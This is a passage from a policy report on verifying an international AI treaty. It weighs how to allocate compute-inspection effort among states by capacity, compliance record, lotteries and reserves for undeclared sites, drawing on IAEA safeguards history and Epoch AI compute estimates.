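By 2016 the Secretariat had updated the plans for the 53 states that already had one, and in 2017 it wrote plans for 62 more. By the end of 2019, however, the only states with a plan but no Additional Protocol were 27 that had little or no nuclear material. Brazil, which had 23 facilities and no Additional Protocol, therefore still had no plan. The old criteria were to remain the main basis for inspecting declared sites in countries like Brazil anyway. So the fear that officials would use their judgment against a country with a large nuclear industry and no Additional Protocol had hardly been tested.

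In 2019 a paper by two senior safeguards officials acknowledged concerns about how well the teams that evaluate each state were working. The agency began a two-year project to standardize the teams' methods. The project and the agency's newer planning software should reduce accidental differences between teams, but the agency's own staff still do the checking. In December 2020 Mayhew described the concept as still under debate. In June 2026 even the European Union, which supports the concept, was asking for more information.

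### Whether using a state's record is discriminatory

Some governments might reject any use of a state's record, even by honest officials. They could argue that states under the same treaty deserve equal treatment, which means equal inspection for equal capacity. On this view, weighing records is discriminatory because it gives Aldora and Brevia different amounts of inspection although they have the same capacity.

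The principle that states under the same treaty deserve equal treatment protects less than it seems to. The IAEA promises equal treatment to states *with the same type of agreement*, and the nuclear-weapon states have their own type. An AI treaty could exempt the United States and China in the same way, and its drafters could still call it nondiscriminatory.

The argument depends mainly on what "equal" means. In the table, delays at Brevia's gate give operators time to clean up half of the misused racks, as before.

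| What is equal | Person-days, Aldora | Person-days, Brevia | Chance of detection, Aldora | Chance of detection, Brevia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection days | 103 | 103 | 90% | 68% |
| Detection probability | 103 | 185 | 90% | 90% |
| The procedure, using the published multipliers of 0.8 and 1.3 | 80 | 130 | 83% | 78% |

*Chance of catching a violation that uses ten racks for one quarter.*

Equal inspection days are the easiest to verify, but they let Brevia benefit from keeping its gate locked. A government that insists on them has to explain why Brevia's neighbors should accept a 68% chance of detection when they could have 90%. Equal detection probability is much easier to defend against the charge of discrimination, because Brevia can end the extra days by opening the gate.

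The American and Russian experts define nondiscrimination as using common criteria to decide how intensively inspectors work in each state, so the amount of work may differ with the facts. This is close to the IAEA's position. A common procedure can still be unfair. A rule that added ten days of inspection for any state whose AI regulator had fewer than twenty employees would apply to everyone but fall mostly on poor countries. It would be defensible only if small regulators made inspections take ten days longer.

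The objection is stronger against discounts, because nothing about Aldora's racks justifies fewer checks. Another state with as many chips but a shorter record would get the full 103 days. States can agree to reward a good record this way, as IAEA members did with integrated safeguards, but the discount should be open to every state on the same terms, including states that start with a poor record.

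### Who judges, and who sees the reasons

At the IAEA, a team of staff evaluates each state, and its findings go to a director, a departmental committee and finally the director general. An AI inspectorate could do more to separate the people who gather facts from those who score them. For example, inspectors would record that an operator kept them waiting for 47 hours and blamed a fire alarm. Colleagues who didn't know which country it was would then decide whether the excuse was acceptable. This could work for single events but not for a state's whole file, because anyone would recognize a country with a third of the world's chips.

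Some participants in the NTI project suggested appointing a "safeguards auditor". Under an AI treaty, an auditor from outside the inspectorate could look for patterns that no single case would reveal. Suppose officials excused 12 of 40 long delays in states allied with the largest donor, but only 4 of 40 in other states. The auditor could then read those 80 files to see whether the difference had an innocent explanation, such as a bad storm season.

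The inspectorate also has to decide who sees the reasons for its judgments. In 2012, Iran wanted the IAEA's reports to leave out "confidential or detailed information" unless the state concerned agreed. Canada objected that the agency already protected confidential material and that members needed the detail. Canada's position seems better for AI. A treaty could protect a company's trade secrets without letting Brevia stop the inspectorate from publishing that its declaration was late.

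Brevia should see every fact used against it and the number of days each one adds. Other members could see the same list a month later, after Brevia has had time to correct mistakes in it. The inspectorate would keep secret the dates of unannounced visits, the sites and racks it had selected, and any analytical methods that a cheat could exploit. Brevia could hide a training run more easily if it knew which racks inspectors would check, but knowing that they will spend 185 days in the country next year wouldn't help it much.

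### Appeals

Consultation gives a state a hearing but leaves the decision with the same officials. An AI treaty could add an appeal to a small panel of technical experts whom the inspectorate does not employ. The panel would decide whether officials had the facts right and had applied the table correctly. It would not decide whether Brevia was trustworthy, because trustworthiness is not one of the table's criteria.

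Extra inspections should continue during an appeal. Otherwise a government with something to hide could appeal every decision to delay them for a few months. If Brevia proved that a flood had closed the road to its data center, the inspectorate could subtract the extra days from next year's total, as long as the total stayed above the minimum.

Other states may want to appeal too, for example if they think Aldora's discount is too generous. They should be able to submit evidence, but letting them block the discount would turn every yearly plan into a diplomatic fight. A right of reply would be less disruptive. Iran proposed in 2012 that states be able to insert their views in the IAEA's annual safeguards report. An AI inspectorate could print Brevia's explanation beside its own finding so readers can compare them.

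### Tips from rival governments

An inspectorate that ignored tips would probably miss some hidden data centers. But a government could use false tips to harass a rival or to send inspectors into buildings it wanted to learn about.

The IAEA uses outside information to plan its activities but is supposed to base its conclusions on its own findings. According to Mayhew, the agency can act on an allegation only if it names a location that inspectors can visit. Mayhew also notes that the agency quickly judged as "not authentic" information that the United States used to justify invading Iraq. The case shows that the agency could reject bad information from a powerful member, but not how often weaker allegations influence its planning.

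If each tip led to a visit of five person-days, 20 false tips about Brevia would take 100 person-days, almost a full year's normal inspection. If officials took those days from Brevia's routine schedule, inspectors would also be less likely to detect violations at its declared sites. An AI inspectorate should therefore draw the days for these visits from a separate reserve. A tip could lead to one visit, but it should not change Brevia's record or next year's schedule unless inspectors confirmed it.

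Inspectors could also record how accurate each source's tips have been. If one government had sent 20 specific tips and all were wrong, its next one could wait behind tips from better sources. A completely fixed ranking would be risky, since that next tip might be right. When inspectors arrive, they should tell Brevia what the allegation is, though not necessarily who made it, so that Brevia can offer an explanation. Some of the NTI participants thought the IAEA might want a standard procedure for receiving such information. States negotiating an AI treaty could write one before anyone makes an accusation.

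### Leaving part of the choice to chance

Inspectors would already choose racks at random within each site. The treaty could also distribute some inspection days among states by lottery, with each state's chances in proportion to its chips. No official could steer the days assigned this way toward an enemy or away from a friend. The Chemical Weapons Convention's weighted selection of factories is a partial precedent.

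The lottery would also test the officials' judgment. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 serial numbers chosen by lottery and 1,000 in states that officials selected because of those states' records. If they find 20 errors in the first group and 60 in the second, the officials are finding real problems. If they find 20 in each, the officials' judgment is adding nothing and the treaty could reduce their discretion. Declaration errors are better for this test than violations, which would probably be too rare to compare. The environmental regulator in Gujarat passed a similar test.

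A fifth of all inspection days might be enough to start with. A larger share would reduce the harm from bias but leave fewer days for sites with known problems.

States would need proof that the draw was honest, without learning the result in advance. The inspectorate could choose a secret number and publish a coded fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later change. Each state would then submit a sealed number of its own, and a computer would combine all the numbers to select the visits. The inspectorate couldn't steer the result because it would have fixed its number first, and states couldn't predict the result without knowing that number. After the visits, the inspectorate would reveal its number so that anyone could repeat the calculation.

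### When the largest states influence the judges

The United States and China would most need inspecting. They would probably also supply much of the inspectorate's money, many of its experts and most of its foreign intelligence. The MIRI draft would add to their influence by giving each of them a veto over extra monitoring.

Removing nearly all discretion would be safer for these two states. Both would have the same floor, and neither could earn a discount. A locked gate or a late declaration would add the extra days set in the published table, with no vote needed. A state could cancel those days only if its rival and most other members agreed. Requiring the rival's consent would stop either state from protecting itself alone, and requiring the wider majority would make it harder for the two to agree to go easy on each other.

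Washington and Beijing might refuse even this. They could fall back on equal inspection quotas, as in New START, and treat any obstruction as a violation. Equal quotas would give up equal detection probability, but both governments could at least see that they received the same number of visits.

The NTI project gives some reason to think that professionals from rival countries can work together. Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA often agreed with each other against former government officials, although the organizers had expected disagreements to follow national lines. Mixed American and Chinese teams might therefore be able to score events fairly. The evidence is limited because the organizers picked the participants and nobody's inspection schedule depended on the outcome.

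Strict rules for the two largest states could also shift the bias to decisions about other states. If Washington and Beijing couldn't influence their own schedules, they could still press officials to excuse their allies. Officials might treat every delay by Corvia, which hosts a large data center for foreign companies, leniently because Washington or Beijing wanted the site left alone. The auditor should therefore compare decisions about American allies, Chinese allies and states close to neither, and publish the results every year.

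## Correcting for a record that misleads or changes

Even fair officials using a fair table will treat a state wrongly if its record is false or out of date. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a good record because inspectors saw only the sites it had declared. Other states' good standing came into question when old secrets came out or when fighting kept inspectors away. An AI inspectorate would have to search for what states had not declared and be ready to quickly end any reduction in inspections.

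### Iraq's clean inspections

IAEA inspectors made a routine visit to Iraq's nuclear facilities in early April 1990. The agency published the result at Iraq's request, and Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations asked for it to go to the Security Council. The text, attached to Al-Anbari's *Lettre datée du 23 mai 1990, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1990), reported that Iraq had duly accounted for all its safeguarded material. A British minister told Parliament that inspectors had again concluded in November, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, that they could account for everything (Hansard, 1990). A week later, the minister declined to seek a report on the inspection's reliability because the government had confidence in the agency's procedures (Hansard, 1990).

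Later writers often quote the agency as calling Iraq's compliance "exemplary". Milhollin (1993), in *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*, testimony to the US Congress, and Hymans (2014) both used the word. Milhollin did not name the official or document it came from, so the agency's published statements, which covered only safeguarded material, are better evidence of what it certified. Milhollin accepted that Iraq's cooperation had been exemplary at the places the agency inspected, but said Iraq was making its bomb elsewhere.

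Before the war, according to Thome (1992), a former senior safeguards official, the IAEA knew only what it learned from inspecting the Tuwaitha research center twice a year. Iraq carried out most of its secret activities in undeclared buildings at that same center, according to a 2004 article in the IAEA's bulletin. One of these, Building 85, was completed in 1984 and designed partly for uranium enrichment work (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2011). Iraq also hired a Yugoslav state company to build an enrichment plant at Tarmiya for more than $100 million.

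Iraq also knew how inspectors worked. Milhollin testified that the Iraqi official who later told the IAEA about one violation had once been an inspector there and had used that experience to outwit the agency.

Even the declared uranium was less secure than the November inspection suggested. It included 11.9 kilograms of lightly irradiated uranium, enriched to 93%, that Iraq had bought from France. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had intended to divert all their highly enriched uranium after that inspection. The plan, as described in a history from the Federation of American Scientists, was to extract the uranium from reactor fuel, enrich part of it further in 50 centrifuges and turn it into metal. Iraq might have had enough for one low-yield weapon by the end of 1991.

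Inspectors had come in April and November, so they would probably have returned in the spring and found the fuel missing if Iraq had let them in. Even if the November count was accurate, it was no guide to what Iraq would do in December.

Iraq's declarations were still unreliable after its defeat. According to FAS, in April 1991 Iraq listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Al Sharqat. By then the Security Council had given inspectors much wider powers. They made short-notice visits to Tarmiya and several other sites that June and July, according to an IAEA chronology.

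A case like Iraq's would defeat both ways of dividing AI inspections. Suppose Brevia declares 300,000 H100-equivalents and hides another 100,000 in a warehouse. At one person-day for every 4,000, the capacity rule gives it 75 person-days a year when it should get 100. If Brevia also files its declarations on time and lets inspectors in, its good record could earn it a multiplier of 0.8, which cuts the 75 to 60. Hiding chips while appearing cooperative would then have reduced its inspections by 40%, and the hidden chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months.

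### Effort reserved for undeclared sites

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, drew on the Iraqi case and concluded that ruling out undeclared facilities was probably more important than making small improvements at declared ones. It also warned that if checks at declared sites became too weak, states would be more tempted to cheat there.

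An AI inspectorate could start by reserving a fifth of its verification effort (200 of 1,000 person-days) to search for hidden data centers, then divide the rest among states. A cut of a fifth at declared sites would lower the detection probability in Aldora only from 90% to 83%, and the search would give inspectors some chance of finding a hidden site. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever method is less likely to expose it, so it makes little sense to push the detection probability at declared sites to 90% while the probability of finding hidden ones stays near zero.

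The figure of a fifth is a guess, because nobody knows how many days it takes to find a hidden data center, and the answer would change as operators got better at disguising their sites. The inspectorate could test itself by asking a friendly state to build a decoy site, or to leave an existing one off the register, and timing how long analysts took to notice.

Declared capacity should not determine how the search for hidden chips is divided among states, because a state could then reduce its share of the search by hiding more. Analysts could start with chips that are unaccounted for. Suppose sales records show that Brevia has received 430,000 H100-equivalents. It has registered 400,000 and certified the destruction of 10,000, which leaves 20,000 unexplained. Those 20,000 would take about a year and seven months to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations but 14 hours to complete one of 10²⁴, so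 the lower the treaty's limit, the more urgently analysts would need to find them. Some of the search should also cover states with few or no declared chips, because a company could put a data center there to avoid scrutiny.

A good record should not reduce a state's share of the search for undeclared sites. Years of accurate declarations are at least some evidence about the next declaration, but they are much weaker evidence about a warehouse that has never been declared. Iraq's record was similarly weak evidence about its undeclared sites.

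Searching also requires rights that inspectors in Iraq lacked. The 2004 IAEA article argues that if inspectors had had wider access, Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. It adds that the agency would have learned more about Iraq's intentions from a fuller declaration, public sources and information from other governments. An AI treaty could give inspectors access to every building on the grounds of a declared data center, including any that the operator describes as offices or storage. To find sites elsewhere, the inspectorate would depend heavily on tips. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the IAEA's success in finding undeclared activities to depend significantly on whether governments shared intelligence.

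Milhollin wanted a separate body to do the searching because the IAEA promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it. Milhollin argued that a discovery would embarrass an agency that had helped make the exports acceptable. An AI inspectorate can avoid that conflict if it doesn't also promote AI. But separating the searchers from the ordinary inspectors would have a drawback. Inspectors who visit the same site every quarter are the most likely to notice a new building with its own electrical transformer, and they should work with the analysts who can find out what it is.

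### When a state's past or present changes

South Korea appeared to have nothing to explain until 2004, when it disclosed its scientists' secret nuclear experiments. Its Additional Protocol took effect that year, and the protocol's wider reporting duties probably helped bring the experiments to light.

Under an AI treaty, a disclosure like this should change how officials count the years before it. If Aldora reveals that a state laboratory ran a forbidden training job four years ago, officials should no longer count the years since then as clean, and a discount based on them should lapse. But Aldora should be able to earn the discount back sooner than a state that inspectors had caught. South Korea was under integrated safeguards within ten years.

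One state lost that conclusion for 2019. The summary at the front of the IAEA's report doesn't name the country, but someone wrote "LIBYA" beside it in a copy that circulated outside the agency, and the main text confirms the note. Libya had declared nuclear material at one location, and the agency had been unable for some time to verify what happened to it. Davenport (2020), in *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, thought the unstable security situation had probably kept inspectors from their work.

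Libya had already recovered from a much worse record. It had failed to report imports of uranium hexafluoride in 1985, 2000 and 2001, according to the IAEA (2008). It later gave up its weapons program and asked the agency to verify that its activities were peaceful. Although Libya lost the conclusion for 2019, the agency did not find that it had gone back to cheating. The agency still concluded that Libya's declared material had remained in peaceful activities, and it kept integrated safeguards partly in place.

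The danger of leaving a site unvisited became clearer in 2023. Inspectors had planned to visit a Libyan site outside government control in 2022, but poor security delayed them until March 2023. They then found that ten drums holding about 2.5 tons of natural uranium were missing (Reuters, *Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member States*). Later that month, the IAEA told its members that most of the uranium had turned up at the same site (Reuters, *Exclusive-IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for*, 2023). It is unclear whether this was the site that caused the trouble in 2019.

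A state can keep the broader conclusion even when inspectors cannot reach some of its nuclear material. In 2019 inspectors could not make a planned check at a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, but the IAEA still drew the conclusion for Ukraine. Japan kept it too, although nobody could get to the fuel inside the three damaged reactors at Fukushima. The agency watched those reactors with remote cameras and radiation detectors, and made frequent short-notice visits, so that nobody could remove the fuel unnoticed. Officials under an AI treaty should likewise ask whether another check can fill the gap before they end a discount.

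A government can also change its policy. On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. Davenport reported that in May 2020 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA warned that cooperation was "not the only option". Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol only provisionally.

### Trust in Japan, Germany and South Korea

Japan, Germany and South Korea all had the broader conclusion for 2019. All three have since discussed nuclear weapons more openly. In 2025 Friedrich Merz, who became Germany's chancellor that year, called for talks with France and Britain about extending their nuclear protection to Germany, but ruled out a German bomb. That December an official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government responded that its policy against them had not changed.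 Polls in South Korea have for years found large majorities in favor of the country having its own nuclear weapons.

None of this violates a treaty, and such talk should not add inspection days under a system that counts only facts relevant to the inspectors' work. Much of the debate is also about protection by allies, and a public argument is hardly a sign of concealment. But it does show that political trust can weaken for reasons outside a country's conduct. All three governments rely on American protection, and doubts about it could change their calculations even if their nuclear accounts stayed the same.

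If inspectors had cut their work in Japan on the assumption that it would never want a bomb, they would now have to decide whether one official's remark was enough to reverse the cut. It would be better never to make such assumptions, and an AI treaty could avoid them by letting every reduction in inspections expire after a year unless the latest inspections support renewing it. Aldora would then keep its reduction because inspectors had recently checked its racks and logs, regardless of its government's reputation.

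### Restoring full inspection

If a discount ended only when it expired, the inspectorate could wait up to a year after something went wrong before returning to full inspection. The treaty should therefore list events that restore full inspection sooner. For Aldora, full inspection means 103 person-days a year. The largest discount that keeps the chance of detection at 80% or higher would reduce that to 74 person-days. The table is a proposal, and its periods would need testing.

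| Event | What returns to the full level, and when | How the state earns the discount back |
|---|---|---|
| An error that the state corrects within 30 days | The affected site, at the next visit | Two accurate declarations in a row |
| War or disaster keeps inspectors out, and no other check fills the gap | The rest of the state, within 30 days | Inspectors verify the closed site |
| The state discloses an old violation | The whole state, within 30 days | Inspectors resolve their questions, then two clean quarters |
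| Remote readings stop for three days, or sealed logs are missing | The affected site, at once | Inspectors recover or reconstruct the records |
| The state refuses access or records that it owes | The whole state, at once | Four clean quarters and a check of old logs |
| The state gives notice that it is leaving | The whole state, at once | It cancels the notice, then four clean quarters |

The head of the inspectorate would confirm that an event had happened, and full inspection would follow without a vote and continue during any appeal. The member states' council would need to vote only to go above the full level. This is the right default because restoring inspection by mistake would take Aldora and the inspectorate only about seven person-days a quarter, whereas a wrong decision to wait could give a government time to finish a forbidden model.

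IAEA experience suggests that serious access problems are fairly rare, so automatic triggers would probably not be a nuisance. According to Davenport, three states kept inspectors out of certain areas within declared facilities in 2019, and the agency resolved only one of these cases that year. Five states failed to give timely access, which brings the total to at most eight of 183 states.

Officials would still have to tell an honest error from a refusal. A state that has made an error can usually show inspectors the chips, correct the register and explain the mistake, while a state that refuses knows what inspectors want and does not provide it. A government that keeps apologizing but never produces the records is harder to classify, so the table includes a deadline. An error that Brevia has not corrected after 30 days, despite an offer of help, would count as a refusal unless something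 outside its control was preventing the correction.

The direction of the errors in a register can also suggest whether a state is hiding chips. Clerks who forget to add new chips make the recorded stock too low, and clerks who forget to remove old ones make it too high. Suppose inspectors check a Brevian hall against the register and find ten mistakes. If both kinds were equally likely, the chance that all ten would conceal chips is about 1 in 1,000. But a fast-growing data center adds more chips than it removes, so honest clerks there would tend to make more mistakes that conceal chips. Officials should therefore first compare Brevia with other states whose stocks are growing. A lopsided result would justify checking more racks but would not prove that Brevia lied.

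After a refusal, four clean quarters would not be enough to restore a government's discount, because it could have stopped cheating on the day it lost the discount. Inspectors should also go back to the sealed logs from the period of lighter inspection. At the 80% floor, they would have checked about 1,487 of Aldora's racks each quarter, 570 fewer than under full inspection. Checking the remaining 570 for each of the past four quarters would take about 29 person-days and raise the chance of catching a ten-rack violation in any one of those quarters from 80% to 90%.

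### When a yearly review comes too late

The IAEA has usually had some time to react. Even Iraq's crash program to build a nuclear weapon, which started with highly enriched uranium the country already had, would have taken more than a year. The agency's report for 2019 is dated April 29, 2020, so its published conclusion could come almost 16 months after a problem in January 2019, although the agency can change its inspection plans during the year.

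In nuclear policy, "breakout time" is how long a state needs to get a weapon once it decides to build one. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep it at about a year. AI inspectors might have much less time, because operators can reassign chips within minutes and shorten a job by adding more. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks it at least plausible that some specific but important change could take hours, minutes or even seconds. Brundage doesn't regard this as self-evident, allows that the most dangerous activities may take months or more, and writes that "we just don't know yet."

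Brundage is more optimistic about monitoring the supply of chips, which depends on very few companies, and about tracking the ten largest data centers. The hundredth largest would be much harder to track. It might be very difficult to tell whether a company had disabled an important safety feature because the feature was slowing down automated AI research. Disabling it would need no new buildings or chips, so neither a capacity count nor a good record would give any warning.

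A trigger can help when a violation is slower. Suppose the treaty bans runs of 10²⁷ operations, and Aldora has 300,000 H100-equivalents at its largest site, as before. Aldora has an excellent record, but a new government takes office in February and decides to cheat.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 15 | The yearly review renews Aldora's discount |
| February 20 | Inspectors make a routine quarterly visit and find nothing wrong |
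| March 1 | The site stops sending meter readings and begins the forbidden run |
| March 4 | Three days without readings trigger full inspection |
| March 6 | Inspectors arrive, with 13% of the run complete |
| April 9 | The run finishes, if nobody has stopped it |
| May 20 | The next quarterly visit would have taken place |
| January 15 | The next yearly review would have taken place |

The yearly review would come more than nine months after the run had finished, and even the quarterly visit would be 41 days late. Inspectors would need to arrive in time, but they would not need a larger sample, because the run uses all 7,500 racks at the site and would probably show up in the first few they checked. If the government turned them away on March 6, the refusal would itself be a warning, and other states would have 34 days left to respond.

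Those 34 days might not be enough to stop the run. Brundage points out that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about it. The margin could also shrink quickly. If Aldora doubled the number of chips at the site, the run would take less than 20 days, and inspectors who arrived on March 6 would find a quarter of it done.

If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the same site could reach it in 56 minutes. A limit that low would require continuous monitoring that raises an alarm within minutes, including in states that have never given cause for concern.

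## A worked allocation among states

So far this report has applied the rules to one or two states at a time, but an inspectorate would have to apply them to all its members at once.

Suppose five invented states, A to E, hold 60, 20, 10, 8 and 2 percent of the 39 million H100-equivalents covered by a treaty, and the inspectorate can spend 10,000 person-days a year. As before, a rack holds 40 H100-equivalents and inspectors check 80 racks per person-day, so they can check about a fifth of all racks each quarter. If they check the same share of racks in every state, they have a 90% chance each quarter of catching at least one of ten misused racks in any given state.

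### Proportional shares and square roots

State D has 8% of the chips, so it gets 8% of the days under a proportional formula. Under a square-root formula, the inspectorate calculates each state's share of the days by taking the square root of its percentage of the chips and dividing it by the sum of all five states' roots, which is 19.62. D's root is 2.83, or 14.4% of the sum, so D gets about 1,441 days.

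| State | Share of computing power | Proportional days | Chance of detection | Square-root days | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6,000 | 90% | 3,947 | 77% |
| B | 20% | 2,000 | 90% | 2,279 | 93% |
| C | 10% | 1,000 | 90% | 1,612 | 98% |
| D | 8% | 800 | 90% | 1,441 | 99% |
| E | 2% | 200 | 90% | 721 | Over 99.9% |

*Chance of catching ten misused racks in a quarter, if nothing delays the inspectors.*

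The square-root rule moves 2,053 days from A to the other four states. Inspectors would then check nearly three-quarters of E's racks every three months, while A, which has thirty times as many chips as E, would become the easiest place to hide a forbidden run. If the treaty bans runs above a fixed size, this allocation is a poor use of staff.

Any state with less than about 26% of the chips receives more inspection under the square-root rule than under proportional allocation. Four of these five governments would therefore have a reason to vote against the square-root rule, and A would have a strong reason to insist on it.

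### Record factors and the fixed budget

Now suppose the inspectorate multiplies each state's proportional share by a factor based on its record. A and C have good records, D has a neutral one, and B and E have kept inspectors waiting.

| State | Record factor | Days after multiplying | Rescaled to 10,000 | With a reserve and a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4,800 | 5,217 | 4,320 |
| B | 1.3 | 2,600 | 2,826 | 2,080 |
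| C | 0.7 | 700 | 761 | 720 |
| D | 1.0 | 800 | 870 | 640 |
| E | 1.5 | 300 | 326 | 240 |
| Reserve | | | | 2,000 |
| **Total** | | **9,200** | **10,000** | **10,000** |

After multiplying, the inspectorate has 800 days left over, because the good records of A and C freed 1,500 days and B and E needed only 700 of them. If it must use its whole staff on these five states, it can multiply every figure by 10,000/9,200, which spreads the 800 days over all five. D then gains 70 days although its factor is neutral. A gets back 417 of the 1,200 days that its good record had removed, so its factor of 0.8 is in effect 0.87.

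The effect is worse in the other direction. Suppose A starts delaying inspectors and its factor rises to 1.2, while the other states behave as before. The total before rescaling is now 11,600, so every state's figure has to shrink by about 14%. The other four states are then inspected less because of A's conduct. D drops from 870 days to 690, and C drops from 761 to 603, which lowers the chance of catching a violation there to 73%. A receives 6,207 days, only 207 more than it would get if its record were ignored. Because A has 60% of the chips, raising its factor also raises the total substantially, and rescaling removes most of the increase.

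The inspectorate can avoid this by not rescaling and letting the total vary. D then gets 800 days in both cases, and its schedule depends only on its own chips and record. But the inspectorate can't predict how many days it will need. With A's good record it would need 9,200 days, and with the bad one 11,600, which is 1,600 more than it has. To be sure of never running short, with factors no higher than 1.5, it would have to plan its baseline around 6,667 days and keep a third of its staff uncommitted.

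### Adding a floor and a reserve

The inspectorate needs staff to search for undeclared sites anyway, and the days reserved for that search can absorb some of the variation. If it reserves a fifth of its days, as suggested earlier, 8,000 remain for declared sites. The proportional shares fall to 4,800, 1,600, 800, 640 and 160 days, and the record factors change these to 3,840, 2,080, 560, 640 and 240.

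The next step sets a floor of about 80% on the chance of detection in each state. Meeting it takes 72% of the days a state would get if all 10,000 were split proportionally. The minimum is therefore 4,320 days for A and 720 for C, which raises A's allocation by 480 days and C's by 160. The other three states are already above their minimums. The final allocations happen to total exactly 8,000 days. With other records the total might differ, and the reserve would have to shrink or grow.

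If A's factor again rose to 1.2, A would get 5,760 days, and B, C, D and E would keep what they had. But the reserve would fall from 2,000 days to 560. A government with a hidden data center could exploit this by obstructing inspectors at its declared sites, which would pull staff away from the search for hidden ones. The reserve therefore needs a minimum, say 1,500 days, and the treaty needs a source of extra money for years when the days above that minimum aren't enough. The fairest way to raise the money would be to charge A for the extra days its delays cause, although the inspectorate would still have to find trained people at short notice.

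### The same exercise with real countries

The best public estimates of computing power by country come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch published the estimate on October 27, 2026, and updated its database on November 12.

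Epoch worked mainly from customs records. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the trade is easier to follow because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The figures show where chips have gone since 2022, which is close to installed compute, though operators may have moved or retired some of them.

Dividing 10,000 person-days in proportion to these shares would give the United States 7,200, China 1,000 and all other states together 1,800. China's figure is imprecise. Epoch estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Replacing the median with the low and high estimates gives totals of about 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

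Converting these figures into shares requires a world total, which was about 20 million H100-equivalents if Google held around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's, as Epoch AI estimated. On that rough calculation, China had between 8% and 15% and would get between 800 and 1,500 person-days of inspection. Epoch AI counted only chips that physically entered China, not computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, so the range suits a treaty that counts chips by location.

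Customs records can also contradict each other. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An inspectorate that relied on Malaysia's figures could credit Malaysia with about $3 billion of equipment that had already left the country.

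An older method was to list known clusters of chips. By Epoch AI's count, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, which would give China 1,500 person-days. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Chinese figures of this kind are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Even so, the 15% is higher than Epoch's newer estimate of 10%. The two figures cover different periods and equipment, though, and the American share has been rising. It reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to 何.

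The unit adds a smaller uncertainty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Epoch divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. The MIRI draft defines the unit by speed on 16-bit numbers, so the two methods could rate some chips differently.

A square-root formula can't be applied to these estimates without knowing how the last 18% is divided among states. If one state held all of it, the United States would get 5,340 days, China 1,990 and that state 2,670. If nine states held 2% each, the United States would get 3,481 days, China 1,297 and the nine states 580 each, or 5,222 in all. Under a proportional formula, the holders of that 18% would get 1,800 days in total, however many there were.

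No public source contains compliance scores for real states under an AI treaty, and invented scores would mislead readers. The table instead uses factors between 0.8 and 1.3, because these bounds are enough to calculate how much states' compliance records could change the allocation.

| | No record factor | Not rescaled | Rescaled to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,200 | 5,760–9,360 | 6,128–8,069 |
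| China | 1,000 | 800–1,300 | 640–1,529 |
| All other states | 1,800 | 1,440–2,340 | 1,190–2,629 |

*The lowest rescaled figure assumes a factor of 0.8 for that row and 1.3 for the others. The highest assumes the reverse.*

Rescaling narrows the range for the United States and widens it for China. In the worst case, China's share drops to 64% of its baseline, below the 72% floor, although no factor is lower than 0.8. The inspectorate would have to apply the floor after rescaling, or a state's share could fall below the floor because other states had behaved badly.

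### Counting only the largest sites

Inspectors short of time might count only the biggest data centers, which are also the easiest to see. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI lists the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (*Huawei Horinger*) and the American one at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts (*Colossus 2*).

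Suppose a treaty covers only the United States and China, and each state's computing capacity equals that of one large site. This example uses Horinger as a proxy for China's largest site.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power since 2022 | 8,780 | 1,220 |
| One large site each, by computing power | 9,321 | 679 |
| One large site each, by electricity | 8,477 | 1,523 |

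*Person-days out of 10,000.*

Counting one site each would cut China's inspection by 44%. Measuring the same two sites by electricity would more than double the result, because Horinger's chips do less work per watt. Horinger still has enough capacity to matter, since on the MIRI draft's assumptions it could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in under five months and one of 10²⁴ in three and a half hours.

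A longer list of large sites would still leave most chips out. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest sites Epoch tracked in July 2026 totaled about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. That percentage is doubtful because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. China had three of the sites, so a formula that counted sites on the list would give it about 5% of the inspection days. Operators could escape such a formula by building more sites of moderate size.

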